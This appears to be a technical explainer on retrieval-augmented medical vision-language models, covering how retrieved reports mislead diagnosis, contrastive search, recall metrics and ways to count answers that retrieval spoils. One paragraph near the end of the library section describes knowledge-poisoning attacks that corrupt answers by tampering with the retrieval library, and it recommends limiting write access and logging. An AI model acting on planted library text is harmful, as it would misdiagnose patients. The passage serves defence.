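# Retrieval in medical vision-language models: how retrieved reports and documents can mislead diagnosis, and how grounding is checked

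## How a medical model uses retrieved reports and documents

A medical vision-language model takes a medical image and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the image or a draft radiology report. It consists of a language model joined to an image encoder, and it generates its output one word fragment at a time. Its medical knowledge is stored in its weights, which stop changing when training ends. Retrieval supplements that knowledge. Before the model answers, a search program finds text in a library that is related to the image or the question and adds it to the model's input. *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, gives the usual reasons for retrieval: language models fabricate information, their knowledge goes out of date, and readers have trouble checking where an answer came from.

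A medical model often retrieves reports that radiologists (doctors who specialise in reading medical images) wrote about other patients. The model receives these reports along with the current patient's image. They can help, but they can also lead the model to attribute another patient's disease to the current one. Anyone who builds or buys such a system therefore needs a way to tell whether an answer is still based on the current patient's image.

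### One X-ray and one question

A model might be given a frontal chest X-ray and asked, "Is there a pleural effusion?" A pleural effusion is fluid in the narrow space between the lung and the chest wall. When the patient is standing, the fluid collects at the bottom and blunts the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, so a small effusion may change only a small patch near the edge of the image.

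First, the search program's image encoder turns the X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the picture. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a small system, built from 2,696 pairs of X-rays and report conclusions, in which this list has 512 numbers. A text encoder turns written reports into embeddings too. Training on matched pairs gives an X-ray and its own report similar embeddings, so a program can compare pictures with text directly.

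The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

To compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the system multiplies their matching entries, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the system first rescales every embedding to length 1, as Samanta's does, it can skip the division. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The arithmetic is the same for embeddings of 512 numbers.

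A high score means that two embeddings are close, but the two patients may have different diseases. In Samanta's internal evaluation, the best match scored 0.980 on average. The system doesn't write a draft when the best match scores too low, a check that blocked none of the X-rays but did block a photograph that was not of a chest. This safeguard is useful, but telling a chest from something else is much easier than telling a small effusion from a clear lung. Samanta also found that search by image alone sometimes returned cases with similar anatomy but different clinical findings.

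The search program keeps the highest-scoring reports, typically the top three or five according to *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early system of this kind. Some systems compare the new X-ray with the text of each report. Others compare it with the X-rays in the library and retrieve the reports for the closest matches. Textbooks need a different method because most of their passages have no image to compare. *HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write search queries from the image and the question, then used those queries to find passages of up to 1,000 characters.

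Next comes the prompt, the complete input that the answering model receives: the X-ray, the question and the retrieved text. The prompt in *RULE* asks for an answer "based on the image and report" and never explains that the report is about another patient. Chen and colleagues were more careful. They put reports and textbook passages under separate headings and added a warning that diagnoses in the reports "cannot be directly used as the basis for diagnosis" and serve only for reference and comparison. Comparison with what, though? The model receives the other patient's words without the other patient's X-ray. (Chen and colleagues tried including the retrieved images too, and average accuracy on three question sets slipped from 79.77% to 78.56%.)

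A warning in a prompt is also only text, like the retrieved reports. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Retrieval Hurts* that pasting reports into a prompt does not add a way to check a retrieved finding against the image. Their system searched with BioMedCLIP and wrote with LLaVA-1.5. If BioMedCLIP retrieved a poorly matched report, that report went straight into LLaVA-1.5's input, and LLaVA-1.5 had only the output of its own image encoder to compare it with.

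Finally, the model answers "Yes." In Chen and colleagues' system, the search takes about half a second per question, and answering takes another 1.4 seconds.

### Answering a question, writing a report

The effusion example belongs to a task called visual question answering. The question names the finding, the model replies with a word or the letter of an option, and a program compares the reply with the gold answer, which is the answer the test set counts as correct. This format makes scoring easy, but random guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right.

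Report generation is harder to do and to score than question answering. The model gets the X-ray and an instruction to write the report, usually a "findings" part followed by a short conclusion called the "impression". It isn't asked about fluid, so it has to mention the effusion without being prompted. It can leave out a finding as well as invent one. When Idoko and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model with no special training in radiology, it missed most of the findings in the radiologists' reports, with or without retrieval.

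Researchers often score a generated report by turning both it and the radiologist's report into labels and comparing the labels. Counting the words the reports share can mislead, because "small left pleural effusion" and "no left pleural effusion" share three words out of four but mean opposite things. The standard labeling tool is CheXbert, a language model that Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained to assign fourteen labels to a chest X-ray report. Twelve are for abnormalities, including pleural effusion, one is for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and one is for "No Finding". The first thirteen can be positive, negative, uncertain, or blank if the report doesn't mention the item. "No Finding" can only be positive or blank.

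CheXbert labels reports nearly as well as a radiologist, with an average F1 of 0.798 on hand-labelled reports against the radiologist's 0.805. F1 combines precision P (the share of reported items that are right) with recall R (the share of true items that get reported) as 2PR / (P + R), so a low value of either lowers the score. CheXbert's F1 was 0.919 for pleural effusion but 0.664 for lung lesions, so a count of invented effusions is more trustworthy than a count of invented lesions. Researchers also have to decide how to treat findings labelled "uncertain". Idoko and colleagues treat them as negative, so their count of invented findings leaves out a model's "possible effusion".

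A more basic limit is that CheXbert reads only the report, not the X-ray. If the radiologist missed a small effusion, the label will be wrong too, and a model that detects the effusion will be marked wrong. It is hard to know in general how often labels and images disagree, but Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) give some idea in *MC-CXR*, a set of test cases on misleading context. They had a radiologist check the X-rays behind 240 labels from CheXpert, the rule-based tool that preceded CheXbert, and the radiologist overruled 26 of them (about 11%).

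Most of these experiments use X-rays and reports from one collection, MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, where a study is the set of images that share one report. The 65,379 patients had all come to the emergency department of a single Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. The radiologists wrote the reports during ordinary care and had access to a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and earlier images. The reports therefore contain statements that nobody could get from the X-ray alone, such as that an effusion has grown since last week.

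A hallucination is, in principle, a finding in the output that the image does not support. Researchers usually check the output against the radiologist's report instead, because that is what they have. Idoko and colleagues likewise define a retrieval-induced hallucination as a finding that appears in the output and in at least one retrieved report but not in the patient's true report. In one of their examples, the output includes a large goitre copied from another patient's report.

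### Whose text is it?

The model receives all retrieved text as a single stream of words, but that text can come from three different kinds of source. Each kind can establish different facts about the effusion.

A **reference report** is a report on another patient's image. It can show how radiologists word a finding and what they tend to mention alongside it. If all the closest matches had effusions, the model might have reason to look more closely at the corners of the lungs, but the matches are only weak statistical evidence about the current patient, not an observation of them. The matches are also often irrelevant. In the test by Idoko and colleagues, 72 studies had some abnormality, and for 17 of those, none of the three reference reports shared any abnormality with the study.

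**Documents** are passages of general medical knowledge from textbooks, guidelines, articles or encyclopedias. They can describe what a pleural effusion looks like and what else resembles it, but not whether a particular patient has one. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer was "airspace opacity" (a hazy or white area in the lung), but the search returned a passage on how to diagnose a pleural effusion by combining examination, imaging and analysis of the fluid. The passage was medically sound but unrelated to the image. Even a well-chosen passage can only name a sign to look for, and the model still has to find that sign in the X-ray before it can draw the conclusion.

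The **patient's own record** covers the reason for the examination, earlier reports, earlier images and draft notes. It is at least about the right person, and radiologists routinely use it. Withholding it from a model also does harm. *MAIRA-2* (2024), a model that writes chest X-ray reports, normally takes the patient's previous study as input. A version trained without previous studies still wrote comparisons with earlier images it had never received, at close to the 75% rate found in radiologists' reports.

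The record cannot establish the state of the chest today. An effusion in last week's report may be gone because a doctor has drained it. Lee and colleagues add that such text can mislead when it comes from another patient's record by mistake, from a poor summary or from an unfinished draft. The text may also be irrelevant. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) added up to five made-up earlier reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray, to the input for a chest X-ray. With five, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66, while that of GPT-5, a much stronger model, fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

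### Three questions about grounding

Papers in this field often describe an answer as "grounded", but they use the word in different ways. Samanta uses it for a draft that follows the retrieved reports and cites them, and measures it by citation coverage, the fraction of expected markers such as "Case 1" that appear in the draft. Coverage was 0.867. A draft could include every marker and still describe another patient's lungs, and Samanta acknowledges that the measure is an imperfect proxy for correctness.

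A stricter meaning is that the answer rests on evidence that is true of this image and supports what the answer asserts. Checking that takes three separate questions:

1. Does the text support the answer? Anyone can settle this by reading the two side by side, without the X-ray.
2. Is the text true of this patient's image? This takes the X-ray and somebody able to read it.
3. Did the model actually use the text? This takes an experiment, such as removing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

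Suppose the closest reference report contains the words "small right pleural effusion", and the model answers that there is a small right pleural effusion. The report supports this answer, but the answer is wrong if this patient's lungs are clear. If the model answers "No" when the report is removed, then its use of the report caused the error. This is called over-reliance, which means following retrieved text into an error on a question that the model gets right without it.

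If the report and the answer stay the same but the patient does have a small right effusion, the first two questions have favorable answers. The third remains open, because the model may have found the fluid in the X-ray, copied the report, or done neither. As an example of the last possibility, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested a medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, that replied "Yes" to all 2,513 of the yes-or-no questions it answered. It would also be right about this patient. So the question of whether the model used its input applies to the image as much as to the report.

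Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew the same distinction for text-only language models in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. They call this post-rationalisation, and in their experiment up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The output can look the same whether the model used the document or answered from memory, so reading it more closely won't show whether the document had a causal effect.

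The patient's own record can also mislead a model when it is out of date. If last week's report correctly described an effusion that has since been drained, the report still supports a "Yes" when the model is asked whether today's image shows an effusion.

A correct answer sometimes lacks support in the retrieved text. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the image shows a mass, but the search returned, among other things, a report of no abnormalities. Their system correctly answered that there was a mass. Similarly, an effusion can be plain on the X-ray but absent from every retrieved report. If the question is whether there is an effusion, a checker that compares the answer only with those reports would mark the correct "Yes" as unsupported and pass a wrong "No".

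## Choosing the sources and searching them

Before a retrieved report can mislead a model, somebody has to put it in a library and a search program has to pick it out. HeteroRAG, the system that Chen and colleagues built, is a useful example of both steps because it searches for documents as well as for reports on other patients' images. Its library, MedAtlas, has eight parts:

| Part | Size | Main contents |
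|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,104,313 image-text pairs | Hospital reports; figures from research articles |
| Eye | 111,991 image-text pairs | Clinical reports; figures from research articles |
| Pathology | 1,514,058 image-text pairs | Tissue images with captions, or with narration from teaching videos |
| Research | 48.0 million passages | PubMed, an index of biomedical articles |
| Wikipedia | 29.7 million passages | General encyclopedia entries |
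| Textbooks | 14.1 million passages | E-books, exam textbooks and an online medical reference |
| Guidelines | 657,900 passages | Clinical practice guidelines |
| Knowledge graph | 1.7 million terms, 2.9 million relations | UMLS, a database of medical terms and the links between them |

Chen and colleagues call the image-text pairs "reports", but many of them are figures and captions from research articles. In radiology, 612,200 pairs come from PMC-OA and 79,800 from ROCOv2, two collections that draw on published figures and together supply about 63% of the radiology pairs. A caption can help a model name what is in an image. But its author wrote it to make a point in an article, usually about a patient worth publishing, and had no reason to list all the normal findings that a radiologist's report would include.

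### Matching an image with a report

Contrastive training is the method that makes the embeddings of images and reports comparable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, developed it for medical images, using about 217,000 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR. At each step, the training program takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every report. For image i, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

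ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]

Here sᵢₖ is the similarity of image i to report k, so sᵢᵢ is the image's similarity to its own report, and the sum runs over all N reports in the batch. The fraction in brackets is the probability of choosing the right report from the N options. The loss is small when an image is much more similar to its own report than to the others. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probability.

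Suppose a batch has three pairs, and an X-ray has a similarity of 0.6 to its own report and 0.5 and 0.1 to the other two. With τ = 0.1, the three exponentials are about 403, 148 and 3, so the right report gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8, the probability goes up to 0.95 and the loss drops to 0.05.

A second loss works in the other direction, with the model starting from a report and choosing among the N images. Zhang and colleagues took a weighted average of the two losses, while the later CLIP model gives them equal weight (*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, 2026). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which is a simplified version of the medical method, trained on 400 million images and texts from the internet. Zhang, Xu and colleagues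 (2023) then brought the idea back to medicine at a larger scale with *BiomedCLIP*, a model of this type trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical articles. Idoko and colleagues used BiomedCLIP as their search model. Chen and colleagues also started from it, training separate versions for radiology, eye images and pathology.

There is an awkward side to this loss. It counts every other report in the batch as a wrong answer. If two patients in a batch both have small left effusions, training pushes the first patient's X-ray away from the second patient's report, which is exactly the report that a search ought to return. Chen and colleagues used batches of 512 pairs, so this must happen often, above all with normal chests, whose reports are nearly interchangeable. (There is a limit to the damage. If two reports use the same words, the text encoder gives them the same embedding,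 and no amount of training can separate them.)

After training, the program embeds all the reports in the library and stores the results. For each new X-ray, it then only has to embed that one image before it can return the k closest reports.

This search doesn't use the question, so users who ask about an effusion or a fracture get the same reports for the same X-ray. Jimenez-Pano, Escalante and Hernández-Farías (2026), in *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations*, tested the alternatives. They trained a small network to merge the image and the question into one embedding, used it to retrieve five reports, and gave these to an unchanged medical model, LLaVA-Med-1.5. The table gives the model's accuracy (%) on yes-or-no questions from two chest X-ray collections and one collection of eye images.

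| What the search used | IU-Xray (chest) | MIMIC-CXR (chest) | FairVLMed (eye) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.47 | 75.79 | 63.03 |
| Image only | 86.83 | 73.25 | 49.86 |
| Question only | 78.45 | 81.90 | 70.46 |
| Image and question | 76.06 | 82.61 | 90.72 |

No type of query was best on all three collections, and searching by image alone was the best choice on one but worse than no retrieval on the other two. The 90.72% accuracy may also overstate the benefit of merging. Jimenez-Pano and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. On the eye images, AUROC was nearly the same for the merged query (71.26) and the question alone (70.72), so much of the 20-point gain in accuracy may come from the model answering "yes" more readily. Another version, trained to place the merged query close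 to the matching report, reached 88.47% accuracy with an AUROC of 89.30, so merging probably does help on these images. A builder would have to test each type of query on local images and questions.

### Searching for passages that describe no image

Contrastive training needs paired images and texts, which a textbook doesn't provide. A textbook chapter on pleural effusion describes the causes, symptoms, fluid sampling and treatment for patients in general. Training an image encoder to match X-rays with reports gives little reason to expect it to place a given X-ray near a particular paragraph of that chapter. Documents also differ in vocabulary, so a research abstract and an encyclopedia entry on the same disease may share few phrases.

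Chen and colleagues therefore search documents with text queries. They split the articles, encyclopedia entries, textbooks and guidelines into passages that overlap by 200 characters, so that a short sentence at a boundary still appears whole in one of them. A model called the query generator receives the image, the question and a one-line description of each collection, and writes a separate query for each. For the X-ray with a possible effusion, it might search the textbooks for the signs of pleural effusion on a frontal chest X-ray. For the knowledge graph, it writes a term and a type of relation. It can also skip irrelevant collections. MedCPT, a biomedical text search model, finds ten passages per query, and a second pass reorders them and keeps the best two.

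Separate queries also make it easier to retrieve passages from small collections. Guidelines make up only 0.7% of the passages in MedAtlas, so in one pooled search each guideline passage would compete with about 140 passages from other sources.

How does a model learn to write good queries when nobody has marked which passages answer which question? Chen and colleagues produced the labels automatically:

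1. Lingshu-32B, a large medical vision-language model, reads a training image and its question and writes six queries for each collection.
2. The search program runs every query.
3. Lingshu-32B reads the passages that came back, this time with the gold answer in front of it, and judges whether they support that answer.
4. Queries that found support count as good and the rest as bad.
5. A smaller model, Lingshu-7B, learns to write the good queries from the image and the question.
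6. Preference tuning then trains it to favour the good queries over the bad ones.

For one training question, the loss in the last step, as Chen and colleagues give it, is

L = −log σ( β log [M(Q₊) / M₀(Q₊)] − β log [M(Q₋) / M₀(Q₋)] )

M(Q₊) and M(Q₋) are the probabilities that the model writes the good and bad queries, respectively, for this image and question. M₀ gives the same probabilities for a frozen reference copy of the model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the model, compared with its frozen copy, makes the good queries more likely relative to the bad ones.

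Training made the queries differ more between collections. An untrained model that rewrote the question for each of the five collections produced queries with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for the trained generator. Chen and colleagues had no list of correct passages to check whether the trained generator's queries found better ones, so they looked at the final answers. When they replaced the generator with a search by image and question embeddings, accuracy fell from 80.42% to 75.67% on 1,200 radiology questions and from 86.00% to 83.92% on 1,200 eye questions. It also fell from 72.89% to 66.76% on pathology, but that set has only 343 questions, so the drop amounts to 21 questions.

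The accuracy figures don't show one weakness of this approach, which is that the generator writes its query from the image, so the query already contains a first guess at the diagnosis. If the model mistakes a hazy patch for fluid, its query will be about effusions, and the search will return sound textbook passages about effusions. The labels don't guard against this very well either, because "supports the gold answer" compares the passage only with the text of the answer. A passage can support the answer without describing anything the model could look for in the image.

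### What recall at 5 measures

The standard score for a search program is recall at k. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to embed all N images and all N reports in a test set, compute the similarity between every image and every report, and check how high each image's own report ranks.

Recall@k = (number of images whose own report ranks in the top k) / N

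Chen and colleagues used 2,000 test pairs for each type of image, so random guessing would give a recall at 5 of 0.25%. In radiology, CLIP scored 6.45%, BiomedCLIP 30.20%, and their own retriever 79.40%. For eye images, BiomedCLIP scored 13.45% and their version 47.55%. For pathology, the scores were 28.85% and 77.35%.

Some of these large gains come from the way the test was built. Chen and colleagues split their collection into training and test pairs at random, so their retriever, unlike most of its rivals, had trained on more than a million pairs from the same sources as the test. Three of the rivals were copies of BiomedCLIP that Chen and colleagues trained on the smaller collections of earlier systems, and the best of these scored 44.25% in radiology. Chen and colleagues' retriever may also have learned to recognise some of the patients. MIMIC-CXR supplied 209,600 of the radiology pairs,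 and its patients average about 3.5 studies each, so a random split will often put one X-ray of a patient in the test set and another in training.

The score also depends heavily on what else is in the pool. When Zhang and colleagues tested their model, BiomedCLIP, on figures from articles, the right caption ranked in the top five of 725,739 candidates more than 77% of the time. The same model scored only 30.20% in the radiology test, which had 2,000 candidates. Figures from articles include charts, microscope slides and scans of every part of the body, so most are easy to tell apart, whereas chest X-rays all look much alike. A recall score is therefore a poor guide to how a search will do in a particular hospital unless the pool is described.

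Recall at k measures how often a search returns the image's own report among the top k results. In real use, nobody has written that report yet when a new patient's X-ray arrives, so the search needs to find reports about other patients with the same disease. If the top five reports all describe small left effusions like the one in the image, and the image's own report comes sixth, recall at 5 counts the search as a failure. It counts the search as a success if the image's own report comes first, followed by four reports about fractures.

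Some researchers change the definition of a correct result to suit the task. *RadIR* (2025) reports recall both for using an image to search reports and for using an image to search other images. Only the paired report counts as correct in the first task, while any image with a similarity above 0.9 counts in the second.

Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026), in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, directly tested whether retrieval finds similar images from different patients. They collected 86,144 pairs of images from published case reports. In each pair, one report cites the other, and both images show the same type of abnormality in the same part of the body on the same type of scan. BiomedCLIP ranked a matching image in its top ten for only 21.5% of about 8,100 test images. Training on the new pairs raised this to 28.3%. Adding a short text that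 named the finding raised it further, to 43.0%, but in diagnosis the user is still trying to identify the finding.

Those percentages understate how well the search works, because the test counts only the pairs on its list, and an unlisted image may match just as well. A radiologist reviewed the top five results from 17 searches in which the trained model used both image and text. In 12 of the searches, at least one result had the same diagnosis. The search is still far from reliably returning the right disease, even when the query names the finding.

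Another way is to compare the findings themselves. *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for chest CT scans using the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings two patients share divided by the number that either of them has. If one patient has an effusion and an enlarged heart, and the other has an effusion and a nodule, the index is 1/3. The paper averaged the index over the ten closest matches. For lung findings, comparing scans with scans gave 0.351 and comparing scans with report text gave 0.313. Scan-to-text search, which HeteroRAG uses for reports, also did worse for the heart, esophagus and aorta.

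The best possible choice of ten matches from the same library would have scored 0.992 for the lungs, so the library contained good matches that the search didn't find. Liang and colleagues trace these misses to the image embeddings. In one widely used CT model, two directions out of 512 accounted for 90% of the variation between scans, which makes it hard to distinguish one lung disease from another.

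*M3Retrieve* (Acharya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a public starting point for testing document retrieval, with 1.2 million texts and 164,000 queries that combine images with text, across 16 medical fields. To test report retrieval, a builder can take a few hundred local images with known findings and count how often the retrieved reports share those findings.

### Deciding what goes into the library

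Adding reports to a library helps only if it lacks good matches. Idoko and colleagues searched 400 studies and warn that a clinic with a few hundred old reports will often have no suitable match for a new patient. Their studies came from just 99 people, so three "similar cases" could all come from the same person. Liang and colleagues had tens of thousands of scans and nearly perfect matches for the lungs. In that case, a better image encoder would help more than another ten thousand reports.

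The share of normal studies in the library matters too, since normal X-rays often retrieve abnormal reports. If a fraction p of the library is normal and the search takes no account of disease, the chance that all three retrieved reports are normal is roughly p³. In Idoko and colleagues' test set, 28 of the 100 studies were free of labelled abnormalities. A library with that mix would give a healthy patient three normal reports only 2% of the time, compared with 51% for a library that was 80% normal. Real search programs take some account of disease, so the true figures should be better. But adding normal reports would also give a patient with an effusion more reports describing clear lungs. It seems sensible to start from the mix of patients the system will be used for, and then measure the errors in both healthy and sick patients.

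A fair test also requires removing the test images from the library, because otherwise the search can retrieve the very report the model is supposed to write. To find these images, Chen and colleagues used perceptual hashing, which gives each image a short code that changes little with resizing or compression, so copies of an image get nearly the same code. They removed every library pair that matched an image in their 11 test collections.

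Hashing won't catch a second X-ray of the same patient taken a week later. The pixels differ, but the effusion, the pacemaker and much of the report's wording may be the same. Idoko and colleagues dealt with this by separating patients, so that no one in the test set had any study in the library. In everyday use, the patient's earlier reports can be valuable, but they belong in the prompt under a separate heading that identifies them as the patient's own record, with their dates. If they are mixed unlabelled with the reference reports, the model can't distinguish the patient's earlier findings from other people's.

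Documents can also be out of date. HeteroRAG's research passages come from the 2025 edition of PubMed, but its guidelines come from a collection that another team assembled for Meditron, a medical language model from 2023. Unless someone has updated that collection, it contains only the old version of any guideline revised since then. Splitting documents into passages makes this worse, because the date is usually on the title page and gets separated from the advice. A builder can attach the publisher, date and edition to every passage, and remove the old version when a new one appears. Outsiders will find some of this hard to check in HeteroRAG, because licences prevent Chen and colleagues from sharing the e-books and some of the guidelines, though they promise lists of the titles.

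Finally, someone has to decide who may add entries to the library. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that tampering with a library can corrupt the answers of models that rely on it. If a hospital lets every department upload files to a shared folder and the system indexes everything there, every department can in effect edit the model's input. The obvious precaution is to limit who can write to the library. A log of who added each entry, and when, also lets staff trace a bad answer to the text behind it and remove that text.

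## Comparing answers with and without retrieval

A model can ignore a suitable report or follow an unsuitable one, so a good search program doesn't guarantee better answers. To find out how retrieval changes a model's answers, a builder has to run the same questions with and without retrieval and compare the answers one by one.

### Three runs of the same questions

The full comparison takes three runs:

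1. Without retrieval, the model receives only the image and the question.
2. With ordinary retrieval, it also receives whatever the search program returns, just as it would in daily use.
3. With mismatched retrieval, it receives reports that the builder has deliberately chosen not to fit the image.

Everything else, including the wording of the question and the model's settings, should stay the same between runs. The builder scores each answer against the gold answer and records the three results for each question together.

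The comparison takes little computing time. Idoko and colleagues ran all three conditions on 100 chest X-ray studies, with three retrieved reports per study, and generated the 300 outputs in 20 to 40 minutes on one modest graphics processor.

The mismatched run estimates how the model answers when the search returns unsuitable reports. Suppose the model correctly finds no effusion in an X-ray, both without retrieval and with ordinary retrieval, but says there is one when given reports that describe other patients' effusions. Then the contradictory text made it abandon a correct reading, and ordinary retrieval was harmless only because the search happened to return suitable reports.

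It is easiest to pick mismatched reports at random, but a random report may well agree with the image. Idoko and colleagues instead chose reports with opposing findings, so that none shared a labelled abnormality with the imaging study. Lee and colleagues had a radiologist rewrite text to point to one particular wrong finding, while keeping details such as location and severity. Their model has to choose among 12 labels, so they can check whether a wrong answer is the one the text implied. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow this check because it has only one wrong answer, so an error copied from the text can't be distinguished from a random one.

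Real searches often return a mix of good and bad text. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 on text questions and found that both switched away from correct answers more often as the share of misleading text rose. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for this technique.) A builder whose system retrieves three reports could test for the same effect by replacing one, then two, then all three with misleading reports.

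Average scores with and without retrieval can hide changes in individual answers. *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models* (2025) tested a diagnosis system with randomly chosen items in place of the retrieved ones, and also with no retrieval. With Qwen2-VL as the answering model, the mean F1 was 0.62 in both conditions. The model may have ignored the random items, or the items may have made some answers wrong and corrected about as many others.

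### What a gain in accuracy can hide

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model answers 700 correctly without retrieval. With ordinary retrieval, it gets 60 of those 700 wrong but answers 140 of the other 300 correctly.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

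Accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, a real improvement. But on 60 questions, retrieval replaced the model's right answer with a wrong one. The net gain of 80 correct answers is the 140 that retrieval corrected minus these 60. It would be the same if retrieval had gained 80 answers and lost none, or gained 300 and lost 220.

The range is nearly as wide for real systems. Chen and colleagues' finished system answered 965 of 1,200 radiology questions correctly (80.42%) with retrieval on, and 892 (74.33%) with it off. From these totals alone, the number of correct answers that retrieval made wrong could be anything from 0 to 235.

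The same four-way count is useful when a builder replaces the search program. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) compared an older keyword search with three newer programs on text questions, counting how often each found at least one relevant passage. On 648 finance questions, with ten passages retrieved for each, one newer program raised the count from 306 to 462, with 184 new successes and 28 new failures. On every collection, each newer program raised the total but also failed on some questions where the keyword search had succeeded.

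It also helps to separate the lost answers in which the model reports a disease that is absent, changing a correct "No" to "Yes", from those in which it misses a disease, changing a correct "Yes" to "No". The two errors cause different harms, and a system could easily make one far more often than the other.

When a model writes reports, the comparison has to count findings instead of answers, because retrieval can lead the model to include an effusion it had missed and add a false fracture in the same report. Idoko and colleagues count a false finding as a retrieval-induced hallucination if it also appears in the retrieved reports.

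### Which total to divide by

Researchers have turned counts like the 60 lost answers into several different percentages, sometimes under the same name.

One option is to divide by all the questions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) did this for upgrades from an old model to a new one, defining the negative flip rate as

NFR = (number of questions right before and wrong after) / N

where N is the total number of questions. For retrieval, "before" means without it and "after" means with it, so the invented test gives 60/1,000, or 6%. This is the figure a hospital would want if it asked how many answers in every hundred retrieval will spoil.

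Another is to divide by the answers that were correct at first, which gives 60/700, or 8.6%. Lee and colleagues define their switch-to-wrong rate this way:

switch-to-wrong rate = (number right from the image alone and wrong with the added context) / (number right from the image alone)

The other 300 questions are left out because the model was already wrong on them, so the text can't have caused those errors. *URAG* (2026), a set of tests for text-only models, likewise separates the questions a model gets right before retrieval is added from those it gets wrong. Irankhah and Arif also divide by the number of questions the model got right before retrieval, but they call the result the "negative-flip rate", so that name now refers to two different formulas.

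The over-reliance ratio in *RULE* divides by the errors that remain with retrieval. In the invented test it is 60/220, or 27%.

Chen and colleagues use three rates, which they call "disalignment":

- Knowledge interference disalignment is the share of questions answered correctly without retrieval that the model gets wrong with it.
- Knowledge usage disalignment is the share of questions answered wrongly without retrieval that the model still gets wrong with it.
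- Modality disalignment needs an unrelated image. Among the questions that the model gets wrong with that image and no retrieval, it is the share that the model gets right once the retrieved text is added.

The invented table contains everything needed for the first two, but not for modality disalignment, which takes extra runs with unrelated images.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
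| Negative flip rate, original formula | 60 lost / 1,000 questions | 6.0% |
| Switch-to-wrong rate; knowledge interference disalignment; negative-flip rate in *RAGFlip* | 60 lost / 700 first correct | 8.6% |
| Over-reliance ratio | 60 lost / 220 final errors | 27.3% |
| Knowledge usage disalignment | 160 still wrong / 300 first errors | 53.3% |

So the same test can be reported as showing 6% or 27% harm. The 53% doesn't measure harm, because the model was already wrong on those questions before retrieval. Despite its name, it also doesn't measure only how well the model uses text. If the search returned nothing useful for 100 of the 160 questions, the search is at fault for those 100.

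The over-reliance ratio can get worse even when a system improves. Suppose a better library raises the number of gained answers from 140 to 240, while the number lost stays at 60. Accuracy rises to 88% and 120 errors remain, but the ratio goes up from 27% to 50% because the lost answers are now a larger share of the errors. A builder comparing two systems should therefore divide the lost answers by a total that doesn't change with retrieval, such as the number of all questions or of answers that were correct without retrieval.

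Dividing by the first results also helps in predicting what retrieval will do for a stronger model. In the invented test, retrieval spoils 8.6% of the right answers and repairs 46.7% of the wrong ones. If a new model gets 900 questions right by itself and those two rates stay the same, retrieval will spoil 77 answers and repair 47, so accuracy will fall from 90% to 87%. In general, with a spoiling rate s and a repair rate r, retrieval lowers accuracy once the model's own accuracy exceeds

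r / (r + s)

which is 84.5% here. The two rates won't stay exactly the same in practice, since a stronger model may be better at rejecting wrong text. But there is evidence of the same trend in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), which tested nine language models on medical text questions. The benefit of retrieval over no retrieval varied between models and generally shrank as the model's own score rose. A comparison made with last year's model may therefore give the wrong answer for this year's.

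### What the 2024 papers measured

In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues measured the over-reliance ratio of LLaVA-Med-1.5 by asking each question with and without retrieved reports. The ratio was 47.42% on IU-Xray chest X-rays, 47.44% on Harvard-FairVLMed eye images and 58.69% on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays.

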